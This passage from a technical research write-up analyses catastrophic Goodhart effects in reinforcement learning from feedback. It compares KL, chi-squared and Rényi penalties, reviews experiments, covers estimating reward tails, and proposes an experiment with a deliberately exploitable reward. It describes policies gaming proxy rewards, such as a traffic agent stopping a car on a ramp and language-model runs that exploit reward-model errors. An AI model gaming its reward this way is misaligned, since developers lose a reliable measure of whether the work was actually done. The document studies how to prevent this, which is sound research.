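If the error is independent of V, the true gain cannot be negative at any β. A higher V always makes a high score more likely, so a policy that favours high scores cannot lower expected V. This guarantee does not extend to real reward models, whose error may depend on V. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gave the example of an expert who may rate ordinary research proposals soundly but could give a very high score to a worthless proposal designed to manipulate them. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured seemed to have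 light tails, yet other researchers saw utility fall during optimization. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and V explains the fall.

Suppose that for outcomes with V = v, the chance of an error above x is about c(v) · x^(−a) for large x. The tail index is then the same for all outcomes, but large errors can be more common for some than for others. As t goes to infinity, expected V under either a hard threshold or the chi-squared policy approaches

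E[V · c(V)] / E[c(V)].

If c is constant, the limit is E[V] and the true gain falls to zero. If c is larger for worse outcomes, the limit is below E[V] and the true gain becomes negative.

The coin example changes if the errors of bad answers are doubled. Good answers still have the higher average score, 2.5 compared with 2, so U and V are positively correlated and a strong chi-squared penalty still gives a true gain. As the penalty is loosened, the gain peaks at 0.23 at a chi-squared divergence of about 2, falls to zero at about 9, and is negative beyond that. Doubling a Pareto error with a = 3 makes large scores eight times as common among bad answers as among good ones, so in the limit only one answer in nine is good and the true gain is −0.78.

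A stronger dependence can drive V to its minimum. For the earlier example with an exponentially distributed V and a minimum error of 1, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that expected V above a threshold t falls like t^(−a), so V falls faster when the error tail is lighter. Expected V under the chi-squared policy falls at the same rate and is about (a − 1)/(2a − 1) · t^(−a). With a = 3 and t = 10, that is about 0.0004, compared with 1 under the base policy.

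With a finite set of outcomes, weakening any of these penalties far enough puts all the probability on the highest-scoring outcome, so the final true reward depends on how good that outcome is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes an example with five possible outputs, two of which are rare, low-quality and overrated by the proxy. The base policy has a true reward of 0.3085. As entropy regularization weakens, true reward rises to about 0.666, then falls to 0.398 at the end of the range computed. Selecting the highest-scoring of many samples first raises true reward to about 0.680, but stronger selection lowers it towards 0.100, well below the base policy. True reward can fall this way without a power-law tail if the highest-scoring output is a bad one.

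### Whether a vanishing gain is catastrophic

When the error is independent, loosening the chi-squared penalty without limit meets the definition of catastrophic Goodhart. Whether the result is actually catastrophic depends on how bad it is to end up back at the base policy.

In the coin example, a developer who sets β far too low still gets slightly more good answers than before training, so on one reading the fall in true gain is not very bad. The reader who objected to the name worried that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that optimization does no harm even in the worst case. Liu and colleagues use the definition of reward hacking from *Correlated Proxies*, which requires true reward to fall below the base policy's. No policy in the table meets this definition, but when the errors for bad answers are doubled, every optimal policy with a chi-squared divergence above about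 9 does.

The other reading is to compare the result with the best the developer could have achieved. Moving from the peak to t = 100 lowers the share of good answers from 93 to 51 percent, which undoes nearly all the benefit of training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, and every row below the peak in the table meets that definition.

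The base policy may also be a bad outcome. In reply to the objection, one of the post's authors argued that if a superintelligent model acted with no more regard for human values than the base distribution, it might irreversibly put the world into a random state. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly calls performance catastrophic when it falls from today's value towards the near-zero value that results from optimizing an uninformed reward. Much worse outcomes are possible, as when an agent maximizes the negative of the true reward, but the definition does not require them. For a chatbot whose base policy already gives mostly acceptable answers, "overoptimization" describes a vanishing gain better than "catastrophe".

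The terms "weak" and "strong" Goodhart have changed meaning, so they do not settle the matter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong when score and true utility become negatively correlated among the highest scores, as they do in the coin example. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when expected V falls to its minimum, weak when expected V stays below some level short of its maximum, and benign when expected V reaches its maximum even though the correlation disappears. By these later definitions, the coin example is weak with either version of the errors, although the share of good answers ends at the base policy's 50 percent in one version and at 11 percent in the other.

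## Training experiments with chi-squared and Rényi penalties

The theory describes exact optima for known reward distributions. Training only approximates those optima, using finite samples and an estimated divergence, so experiments are needed to show whether the choice of penalty matters in practice. Two studies compare policies trained with chi-squared or Rényi penalties to policies trained with KL, and a third compares KL and chi-squared weights in robot planning. The results of the two training studies mostly favour chi-squared and Rényi, while the planning study finds little difference at equal distance. None of the three uses a reward error with a power-law tail.

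### Chi-squared and KL in five environments

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments where optimizing the proxy alone ruins the true reward. In a traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward penalizes commuting time. An unregularized policy stops a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never slows for merging cars. In a diabetes-care simulation, the proxy gives more weight to the cost of insulin than to the patient's health. The other environments are a pandemic simulation, a small gridworld and an RLHF task.

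They tried a range of penalty coefficients for each method, with five random seeds each, and reported the median true reward at the best coefficient. Outside the language-model task, a penalty can compare the two policies' action probabilities, how often they reach each state, or how often they reach each combination of state and action.

| Task and what the penalty compares | Chi-squared | KL | Base policy | No penalty |
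|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, responses | 16.94 ± 0.07 | 16.81 ± 0.27 | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Glucose, states and actions | −47.6 ± 0.6 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | −72.6 | −599 |
| Glucose, action probabilities | −74.8 ± 11.8 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | −72.6 | −599 |
| Traffic, states and actions | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −2.28 | −57.4 |
| Traffic, states only | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −2.28 | −57.4 |

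Glucose and traffic rewards are in thousands, and the ranges are standard deviations across seeds. Across the five environments, chi-squared has the higher median in eight of the 13 matched comparisons and KL in five. In the glucose task, the choice of divergence matters much less than which distributions it compares. With KL, switching from action probabilities to states and actions improves the true reward by about 24,500, and switching from KL to chi-squared then adds about 1,300. The traffic result for states only is the worst for chi-squared, but the standard deviation of 22.6 under KL means at least one KL seed failed badly.

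The main gridworld results give 7.07 as KL's best median, but the full results include a KL run with a median of 7.62. Chi-squared reached 9.17, so it ranks above KL either way.

In the language-model task, a reward model with 70 million parameters supplies the proxy reward, and one with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. Chi-squared's lead of 0.13 over KL is only half the standard deviation across KL seeds. The stronger evidence is that chi-squared's results varied less between seeds. When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' responses with the base policy's, the chi-squared models' win rates ranged from 52.0 to 54.0 percent. The KL models' win rates ranged from 11.9 to 53.8 percent because one of them had learned to exploit the proxy.

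Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty also beat the base policy over a hundredfold range of coefficients, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. This helps a developer who cannot measure true reward and so cannot pick the best coefficient. The result also fits the theory, because a modest cut in the coefficient β can move the exponential KL weights much further than the linear chi-squared ones.

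Laidlaw and colleagues did not vary the reward tails, so their results do not show whether extreme errors caused the KL failures. In the four simulated environments, their method also suppresses extremes by clipping the penalty on each outcome and discarding the top and bottom 1 percent of values when estimating chi-squared. Without clipping, numerical errors stopped the training. But a clipped penalty never exceeds the clipping limit, however far the policy moves, so it could not offset an unbounded reward at any tail index.

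### What the language-model losses penalize

In the language-model runs, the penalty is a term added to the training loss. It is proportional to w + 1/w − 2 for chi-squared and to log w + 1/w − 1 for KL, computed on responses sampled from the new policy. Averaged over those responses, the two expressions equal the chi-squared and KL divergences. Their gradients generally differ from those of the divergences, because differentiating a loss term normally holds the sampled responses fixed and ignores how the update changes which responses the policy samples.

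Let π be the probability that the new policy gives to a response, and let E_π average over the new policy. The expected gradient of the KL term is

E_π[(1 − 1/w) ∇log π] = −E[∇log π].

The first part vanishes because probabilities sum to one. The rest is the gradient of E[−log w], the KL divergence in the opposite direction. This divergence penalizes making ordinary responses rarer but doesn't directly penalize making rare responses common. Moving 5 percent of the probability to one-in-a-billion responses incurs a penalty of 0.05 under E[−log w] and 0.84 under the usual KL divergence. The same calculation for the chi-squared term gives half the gradient of chi-squared plus the gradient of E[−log w].

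If the code follows these formulas and the samples come from the current policy, the experiment compares a penalty that contains chi-squared with one that penalizes rare responses much less than KL does. This might explain the failed KL seed, and it makes the result weaker evidence against KL as the theory defines it.

### Rényi penalties with thickened tails

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on dialogues and then trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A reward model with 0.5 billion parameters supplied the proxy scores, and a stronger one with 1.7 billion judged the results. To make the reward tail heavier, they put the proxy scores on a common scale, then raised the absolute value of each score to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or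 10 and kept its sign. With β fixed at 1, they compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

Under a KL penalty with κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the judged reward rose and then collapsed. Under penalties of order 2 and above, the judged reward typically rose and then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues present these results as curves and do not report variation between seeds.

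If the original scores have normal tails, the transformed scores have stretched-exponential tails, which fall like exp(−c·t^(2/κ)) for some constant c. For κ above 2, these tails make the KL objective unbounded, but every moment is finite, so the experiment cannot test the threshold at a = 2. The levelling off also does not show that the runs approached an optimum, because Zhang and colleagues subtracted the Rényi divergence itself, and the objective with that penalty is also unbounded for these rewards.

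### Penalty strength and reward scale

Rényi divergence rises with its order, so fixing β at 1 makes the penalty stronger at higher orders. Close to the base policy, the order-q Rényi divergence, log E[w^q]/(q − 1), is about (q/2)·E[(w − 1)²], while KL is about (1/2)·E[(w − 1)²]. The order-10 penalty therefore starts out about ten times as strong as the KL penalty. KL with β = 10 might also have prevented the collapse, but Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout.

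The power transformation changes the scale of the reward as well as its tail. If the original scores were standard normal, their standard deviation would rise from 1 to about 1,400 at κ = 8 and about 26,000 at κ = 10. With β still at 1, the penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward by the same factors. Multiplying a light-tailed reward by 1,400 could also cause overoptimization.

Standard GRPO cancels part of this effect. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of a small stabilizing constant. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy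 Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that no advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G − 1), however extreme its reward. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt, so their limit was 1.73.

Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their advantages are −1.21, −0.61, 0.40 and 1.41. Raising the scores to the eighth power changes the top score to 25.6 and the advantages to −0.61, −0.61, −0.52 and 1.73. The best response now counts somewhat more, and the differences among the others nearly disappear. A top score of a million would have almost the same effect as 25.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest that occasional extreme rewards dominate the policy updates under KL, but this normalization would largely prevent that.

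The transformation also preserves the ranking of responses, so best-of-n sampling would return the same response at every κ. It adds no ranking errors and only makes the policy concentrate more on responses that already score high on the proxy. In the theory, however, a heavier tail means larger errors, which rank worthless responses above good ones.

### What finite samples miss

A run of 1,500 steps with a batch size of 8 uses at most 48,000 responses. That is far too few to find the rare outcomes that the unbounded KL objective depends on, unless training reaches them in stages.

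Rare responses also dominate high-order divergences. Suppose log w is normally distributed under the trained policy and the KL divergence is 1. The order-10 Rényi divergence is then 10, but nearly all of it comes from responses whose log w is about 13 standard deviations above the mean. An estimate from 64 responses would typically be about 4. Zhang and colleagues estimated divergence on 16 prompts during evaluation, so the high-order values in their curves could be far too low.

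When a stronger reward model serves as the judge and its score collapses, the policy has probably exploited the proxy. A steady score is weaker evidence of safety, because the judge also makes errors and may share some of the proxy's. The same applies to Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model task.

### Added noise and an exploited reward model

In a second version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the proxy instead of raising it to a power. They drew the noise from heavy-tailed Weibull distributions, whose moments are all finite, and shifted it to have a mean of zero. For Rényi orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the judged reward again rose and levelled off. They list no KL run for comparison.

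The noise formula suggests that the noise was redrawn each time a response was scored. In that case, the noise gives no response a higher expected reward, so a policy cannot learn to exploit it. Under any penalty, the best policy is the same as it would be without noise. This version of the experiment tests whether training copes with noisy updates, which is a different problem from Goodhart's law.

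In a third test, Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts, using a reward model with weaknesses that a policy can learn to exploit. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, and scored the outputs with a separate reward model. Under KL, the training reward kept rising while the separate score rose and then fell. Under both Rényi penalties, the two scores tended to rise together and then level off.

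This is the most realistic of the three tests, because the errors come from the reward model itself. But β was again 1 for every penalty, so the higher-order penalties may have done better only because they were stronger. Zhang and colleagues also found a heavier upper tail in the rewards after KL training than after Rényi training, but the theorems depend on the tail under the base policy, which this measurement does not show.

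### Comparing penalties at equal distance

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) compares KL and chi-squared weights at equal distance from the base policy. Its simulated robots plan by generating 256 random variations on a reference plan, scoring them with a reward model learned from preferences, and acting on a weighted average. The unweighted variations serve as the base policy. The planner computes both kinds of weight directly from their formulas, so imperfect training cannot affect the comparison.

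Bakshi and Bose varied the penalty strength and plotted true reward against the square root of the KL divergence. Within each task, the results for KL and chi-squared weights lie near a single curve. A curve fitted only to the KL results predicts the chi-squared results with an error of 16 to 57 percent of their spread. They conclude that chi-squared weights "help mainly by moving less".

At the same weak penalty, β = 0.01, the results are mixed. On a running robot, chi-squared weights give a true reward of 364, compared with 262 for KL weights. On a hopping robot, chi-squared weights do worse, with 303 compared with 356. On the drawer-opening and plate-sliding tasks, the two differ by less than 5 percent.

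Penalty strength mattered more. Bakshi and Bose's safest method estimates the correlation between proxy and true reward from 100 ranked pairs of plans, and uses it to set the strength of the chi-squared penalty. This amounts to using the square-root objective of *Correlated Proxies* with an estimated correlation. With this method, the robot kept 94 percent of the reference policy's reward on the drawer task and 86 percent on the plate task, compared with 68 and 32 percent with the same reward models and a weak KL penalty.

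The study also supports the covariance formula for small changes. The correlation between proxy and true reward among the planner's variations predicted the initial slope of the true reward to within 6 percent in 11 of 13 settings. Accuracy on held-out preferences was a poor predictor. One reward model ordered 88 percent of held-out pairs correctly, but its correlation with true reward among the planner's variations was 0.07.

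With 256 variations, no plan's weight can exceed 256 and every moment is finite. If the error had a Pareto tail, the two kinds of weight might perform differently at equal distance, because two policies with the same KL divergence can then have very different chi-squared divergences.

### An experiment that would separate the cases

No published training run appears to use a Pareto reward error. Theoretical work on other divergences often excludes such errors too. For example, Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1. A decisive experiment needs an error that the policy can learn to exploit and whose tail index under the base policy is known.

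One way to build such an error is to have the base policy start each response with 30 random tokens, each heads or tails with equal probability. The experimenter fixes a secret sequence of the same length. If a response matches exactly the first k tokens of the secret sequence, its error is

X = 2^(k/a).

The base policy matches at least k tokens with probability 2^(−k), so the error has a stepped Pareto tail with index a and a maximum of 2^(30/a). Each additional match raises the reward, so training can reach larger errors gradually. The rest of the response answers a question that the base policy gets right half the time, with V = 1 for a right answer and V = −1 for a wrong one.

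The experimenter would run this with a = 1.5, 2.5 and 4, using KL and alpha-divergences of orders 1.5, 2 and 4. The moment condition predicts that order 4 keeps the proxy reward under control at all three tail indices, chi-squared at 2.5 and 4, order 1.5 only at 4, and KL at none. Since any fixed sequence length caps the reward, the test is how the results change as the sequence gets longer. For a chi-squared budget of 0.1, the policy with the highest expected proxy reward would give these results with 20 and 30 tokens:

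| Tail index a | Highest error | Standard deviation of error | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10,000 → 1 million | 17 → 55 | 0.019 → 0.006 |
| 2.5 | 256 → 4,096 | 1.23 → 1.29 | 0.199 → 0.194 |
| 4 | 32 → 181 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 0.29 → 0.29 |

For small changes, a KL budget of 0.05 allows about the same distance as the chi-squared budget. With a = 2.5, the KL budget permits a proxy gain of at least 1.6 with 20 tokens and at least 14 with 30. The chi-squared budget limits the gain to about 0.5 at both lengths.

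To separate the effect of a penalty's shape from that of its strength, the experimenter should adjust β so that the runs end at the same divergence. KL and chi-squared can rank policies differently, so this takes one comparison at equal KL and another at equal chi-squared. Feeding the secret sequence to the model gives the exact probability of every partial match, so the experimenter can track the rarest responses without sampling them. The penalty should use the probability ratio of the whole response, because chi-squared summed over tokens no longer protects against catastrophic Goodhart. The training method should also not clip rewards or divide them by the group's standard deviation.

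Some runs should start from a policy that occasionally produces long matches. If chi-squared runs at a = 1.5 avoid catastrophic Goodhart when started from the ordinary policy but fail when started from this one, the ordinary runs were safe because training never found the extreme responses, not because of the penalty.

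## Measured reward tails and the choice of divergence

An experimenter who builds an error into the reward knows its tail index, but a developer with a trained reward model has to estimate it from the scores of sampled responses. Only the highest few scores carry much information about the index, and the estimate has to be fairly precise, because the objective with a chi-squared penalty has an optimum when the index is a little above 2 and none when it is a little below.

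### Estimating the tail index

The usual method is the Hill estimator. It relies on a property of regularly varying variables that *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* (2026) sets out: values above a high threshold, divided by that threshold, approximately follow a Pareto distribution with the same tail index. The logarithm of such a ratio is exponential with mean 1/a, so averaging the logarithms estimates 1/a. The calculation has four steps:

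1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Keep the top k scores and use the next one down as the threshold.
3. Divide each of the k scores by the threshold and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the k logarithms.

If the top four scores are 30, 18, 13 and 11 and the fifth is 10, the natural logarithms of the top four scores divided by the fifth are 1.10, 0.59, 0.26 and 0.10. Their average is 0.51, and its reciprocal gives a tail index of about 1.96.

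The relative error of the Hill estimate is about 1/√k, where k is the number of extreme scores used, so four scores give a very imprecise estimate. Suppose a developer uses 100 extreme scores and gets a = 2.2. The Hill estimate of 1/a is then 0.455 with a standard error of 0.045, and its 95 percent interval runs from 0.365 to 0.544. The corresponding interval for a is 1.84 to 2.74, which includes 2, so the developer cannot tell whether the objective with a chi-squared penalty has an optimum. If the estimate stayed at 2.2, excluding 2 would take about 400 extreme scores, or 40,000 responses if only the top 1 percent count as extreme.

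Basing a Hill estimate on a larger share of the sample reduces random error but brings in ordinary scores that don't follow the power law. In one setting in *From Global to Tail Convergence* (2026), which uses simulated heavy-tailed data, the estimates kept rising as the share of the sample treated as extreme grew, even with 262,144 samples per run.

Another difficulty is that a reward model's zero point is usually arbitrary. Training on comparisons fixes only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the model's preferences. In the example above, this shift would raise the estimated index from 1.96 to 3.3. The true index would stay the same, but estimating it accurately would require much higher thresholds.

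One can instead fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed the threshold. Shifting all the scores does not change these amounts. The shape parameter is again 1/a for a power law, but the standard error is (1 + 1/a)/√k, about three times as large when a = 2.2. The same 100 extremes would then give an interval for a from about 1.4 to 5.9.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) applies this fit to toxicity scores for text from four open language models. The same statistical problems arise with rewards. In a pilot with 100 extremes per condition, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the shape parameter by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts per condition, the difference was 0.009. The pilot estimate was unreliable even though a goodness-of-fit test had accepted every fit in the pilot.

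The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and fitting them directly gave shape parameters of 0.9 to 1.2. Read as tail indices, values this close to 1 would rule out chi-squared. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and used the top 1 percent, the parameters fell to between −0.18 and 0, which indicates light tails. Even on the log-odds scale, two models appeared to differ at one of five thresholds but not at the neighbouring ones. A developer should therefore report the estimate over a range of thresholds rather than pick one afterwards.

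### Measurements of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made the first measurements aimed at this question. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. One outlier suggested a heavy tail, while the Hill estimate settled near 0.20 when it included more scores and fluctuated when it included fewer.

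Taken literally, a Hill value of 0.20 means a = 5, which comfortably satisfies the chi-squared condition. But it need not indicate a power law, because the Hill estimator returns a positive number for any sample of positive scores. For a standard normal variable, it gives about 0.21 from the top 5 percent and 0.13 from the top 1 percent, and falls only slowly toward zero at higher thresholds. The model-written text is a better guide than random tokens because the theory concerns the tail under the base policy, and no developer starts from random tokens.

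Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring sequences with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding adversarial text. The best sequence scored about 2.6 above Llama's average, and Llama would generate it with probability e^(−1340). A policy that used it 1 percent of the time would gain 0.026 in reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 and a chi-squared divergence of about 10^578. The search found no sequence that would let a policy gain much reward at a small divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

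Results are similar for a newer reward model on ordinary text. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, had a small Llama model complete partial answers to competition mathematics problems and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. For two partial answers, with 5,000 completions each, they fitted the tail of a normal distribution to the top 20 percent of scores. The fit explained 99.6 and 99.9 percent of the variation in the quantile plots, better than a normal curve fitted to all the scores. A Pareto tail with an index near 2 would put several scores far off the line, so this is fair evidence against such a tail in the range sampled, but it cannot rule out a heavier tail among completions rarer than about 1 in 5,000.

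A policy can learn to exploit errors in the same reward model, since it was the target in the exploitation test by Zhang and colleagues. They also note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. A reward model can look light-tailed and still be exploitable if the exploits are rare. If one response in a million triggers an exploit, a sample of 16,000 has a 1.6 percent chance of including one, but training that reaches such responses in stages can make them common.

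Many agents now learn from rewards that come from a task instead of a reward model, and these rewards can have much wider ranges. In a code-optimization task from *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an incorrect program earns zero and a correct one earns its measured speedup over the original, with no preset cap. No published study seems to estimate the tail index of such a reward. The training results suggest that ordinary methods may not optimize for the tail anyway. After training with GRPO, the best of 1,024 programs averaged a speedup of 0.98, which means no improvement, while a method designed to favour high rewards reached 7.7.

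### The tail of the reward and the tail of the error

These measurements are all of the proxy reward U. U alone determines whether an optimum exists, but the true gain depends on the error X and the true utility V. A speedup of 50 might come from a better algorithm, or it might be an error caused by a program that exploits a gap in the tests. The reward's tail index would be the same in both cases.

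Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed too. They note that U could be light-tailed while X and V are both heavy-tailed, but consider this unusual. This could happen if a few responses do enormous harm that their reward scores don't reflect. V would then have a heavy lower tail and X a heavy upper tail, while the scores look ordinary. Optimization would not favor these responses for their scores, but it could make them more common by accident, and no measurement of U would reveal the danger.

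To separate the two tails, a developer needs the true utility of the highest-scoring responses, which is easiest to get for problems with checkable answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the reward tails of correct and incorrect answers, and shows that the accuracy of best-of-n sampling at large n depends on which tail is heavier. If correct answers have a tail index of 3 and incorrect ones 2.5, the chi-squared penalty has an optimum, but the highest scores belong almost entirely to incorrect answers, so loosening the penalty would eventually drive accuracy towards zero. A developer could detect this by estimating the two indices separately, but not from a single estimate on the combined scores.

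### Adapting the order to each prompt

Pooling scores across prompts can understate or overstate how heavy the tails are for individual prompts. The sample may miss a rare prompt with a very heavy tail. Prompts whose scores are each normal can also produce a power-law tail when combined, because a normal variable whose spread varies randomly can follow a Student's t distribution.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, estimate a tail parameter for each prompt and adjust the divergence to it. Their method works when the model answers and requires no training. It samples N responses, scores them, estimates the parameter from the top √N scores, and picks one response at random with weights that depend on the estimate. The weights come from a Tsallis divergence, which is a constant multiple of the alpha-divergence of the same order. The order is

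q = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ is the estimated parameter and κ₀ is its median across prompts. A prompt with a small κ gets an order near 1 and nearly exponential weights. A prompt with a large κ gets an order near 2 and nearly linear ones.

The experiments used two mathematics benchmarks and a set of multiple-choice science questions, with three base models, four reward models, and N from 1 to 1,024. As N grew, true accuracy under best-of-n and exponential weights typically rose and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. Chi-squared weights avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally reached higher accuracy than chi-squared without the later decline, though in some combinations it only matched best-of-n or chi-squared. The pattern was similar on open-ended instructions, with another reward model as the judge.

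This doesn't directly support matching the order to a Pareto index, because κ describes how scores approach their upper limit. Hsu and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and apply the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − U). The chance that a score comes within u of the limit is about u^(1/κ). With κ = 1 the scores are uniform, and with κ = 10 about 79 percent of them lie within 0.1 of the maximum. They therefore call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum, whereas in a Pareto tail a few responses score far above the rest. The estimate of κ also depends on where the developer places the upper limit.

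All moments of a bounded reward are finite, so an optimum exists for every order the method can choose. The experiments show that the order can still affect accuracy for other reasons, including how strongly the weights favour the top few of a limited number of candidates. The formula never gives an order above 2, so it could not provide the higher orders that a Pareto index below 2 requires.

### When every reward has a maximum

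One could object to the whole analysis that any real reward has a maximum, as the rewards in these experiments do, so the moment conditions never bind.

Whether this helps depends on how high the maximum is. Suppose the proxy U has a Pareto tail with a = 1.5 and a minimum of 1, cut off at a maximum M. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a proxy gain of G requires a chi-squared divergence of at least G²/Var(U). For large M, Var(U) is about 3√M − 12. The true gain, measured in standard deviations of V, is at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

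| Maximum score | Chi-squared needed for a proxy gain of 10 | Upper limit on true gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 1 million | 0.033 | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 0.0033 | 0.058 |

The median score here is 1.6, so a gain of 10 is about six times the median. Such a gain takes a large departure from the base policy if the maximum score is 100, but only a very small one if the maximum is a million, in which case true utility can hardly change. Smaller gains are possible at lower maximums. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.1, a gain of 1 becomes possible once the maximum reaches 42, and a gain of 3 once it reaches about 1,100.

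The objection is therefore sound for a reward model whose scores span a few units, as Starling's seem to. It is much weaker for a reward such as trading profit, where the largest outcome could be many thousands of times the typical one. A maximum that large also does little to make a KL penalty more effective. With a = 3 and a maximum of 10,000, a policy can reach a proxy gain of 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.03, while the same gain still requires a chi-squared divergence of about 224.

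### Clipping or transforming the reward

If the height of the maximum is the problem, the developer can lower it. Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling itself, which gives even a KL penalty an optimum. In the earlier example with equal numbers of good and bad answers, chi-squared has no optimum if the error has a = 1.5 and the developer does not clip. With clipping, the true gain at a chi-squared divergence of 0.1 depends on the ceiling:

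| Ceiling on the score | Correlation with V | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

No policy at this divergence can gain more than 0.32. The best ceiling is low enough to flatten most of the errors but high enough to preserve a difference between good and bad answers. A ceiling of 10,000 ensures that an optimum exists but has almost no other effect.

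Taking the logarithm is a gentler option for positive rewards. It turns a Pareto variable with index a into an exponential one with mean 1/a, so the KL-penalized objective has an optimum whenever β is above 1/a. The optimal weight is exp(log U/β) = U^(1/β), which is polynomial in the original reward, much as it is under an alpha-divergence penalty without the logarithm. Unlike clipping, the logarithm preserves the ranking of responses, so a worthless response with an enormous score still ranks first.

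Kwa and colleagues object that both methods discard real information when true utility V is heavy-tailed. For example, financial returns have heavy tails, and a stock-trading agent with clipped profits has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Clipping V creates a new error, which is most negative where V is highest. The objection is weaker when the score was never the real goal. They point out that researchers training agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

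Clipping seems easy to defend for a reward model trained on human comparisons, because there is little reason to think that a score far beyond the range of the training data reflects what people want. When the reward is a measured speedup or profit, it may be better to check the highest-scoring outcomes individually before deciding whether to discount them.

### Choosing the order from an estimate

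A developer who keeps the original rewards can choose the order of the divergence to suit the tail. The condition q > a/(a − 1) has a simple form in terms of the Hill value h, which estimates 1/a:

q > 1/(1 − h).

For the estimate of 0.455 from 100 extremes, the minimum order is 1.83, so chi-squared appears to suffice. At the upper end of the interval, 0.544, the minimum is 2.19 and chi-squared fails. The wider interval from the generalized Pareto fit reaches 0.74, which requires an order above 3.8. Zhang and colleagues leave choosing the order from data to future work, and these intervals suggest that the choice is hard because the minimum order varies so much within them.

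If the order of the divergence is too low, the proxy gain has no upper limit at any penalty strength. An order that is too high makes the policy respond less to differences among high scores. Under chi-squared, a response eight times as far above the threshold as another gets eight times the weight, while at order 4 it gets only twice the weight. This weaker response gives up some value when the highest scores reflect real value, but loses little or nothing when they are mostly error. In the latter case, a cap on the density ratio, which is the limit of very high orders, can even do better than chi-squared.

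Choosing the order from the pessimistic end of the interval therefore makes sense unless there is good reason to think the extremes are genuine. If that end is close to a = 1, the required order is so high that a cap or clipping is simpler. High orders also make the divergence harder to estimate from samples.

An order that is safe at first can become unsafe if the developer periodically replaces the base policy with the latest trained one. Each round of optimization at order q lowers the tail index by 1/(q − 1). With a = 3, the first round under chi-squared has an optimum, but the resulting policy has an index of 2, so the second round has no optimum. Taken literally, Starling's Hill value gives a starting index of 5, which would allow three rounds. At order 4 the index falls by only 1/3 per round, so a starting index of 3 would allow five rounds. A cap on the density ratio doesn't lower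 the index. A developer who updates the base policy should therefore either estimate the tail again before each round or keep measuring the divergence from the original policy.
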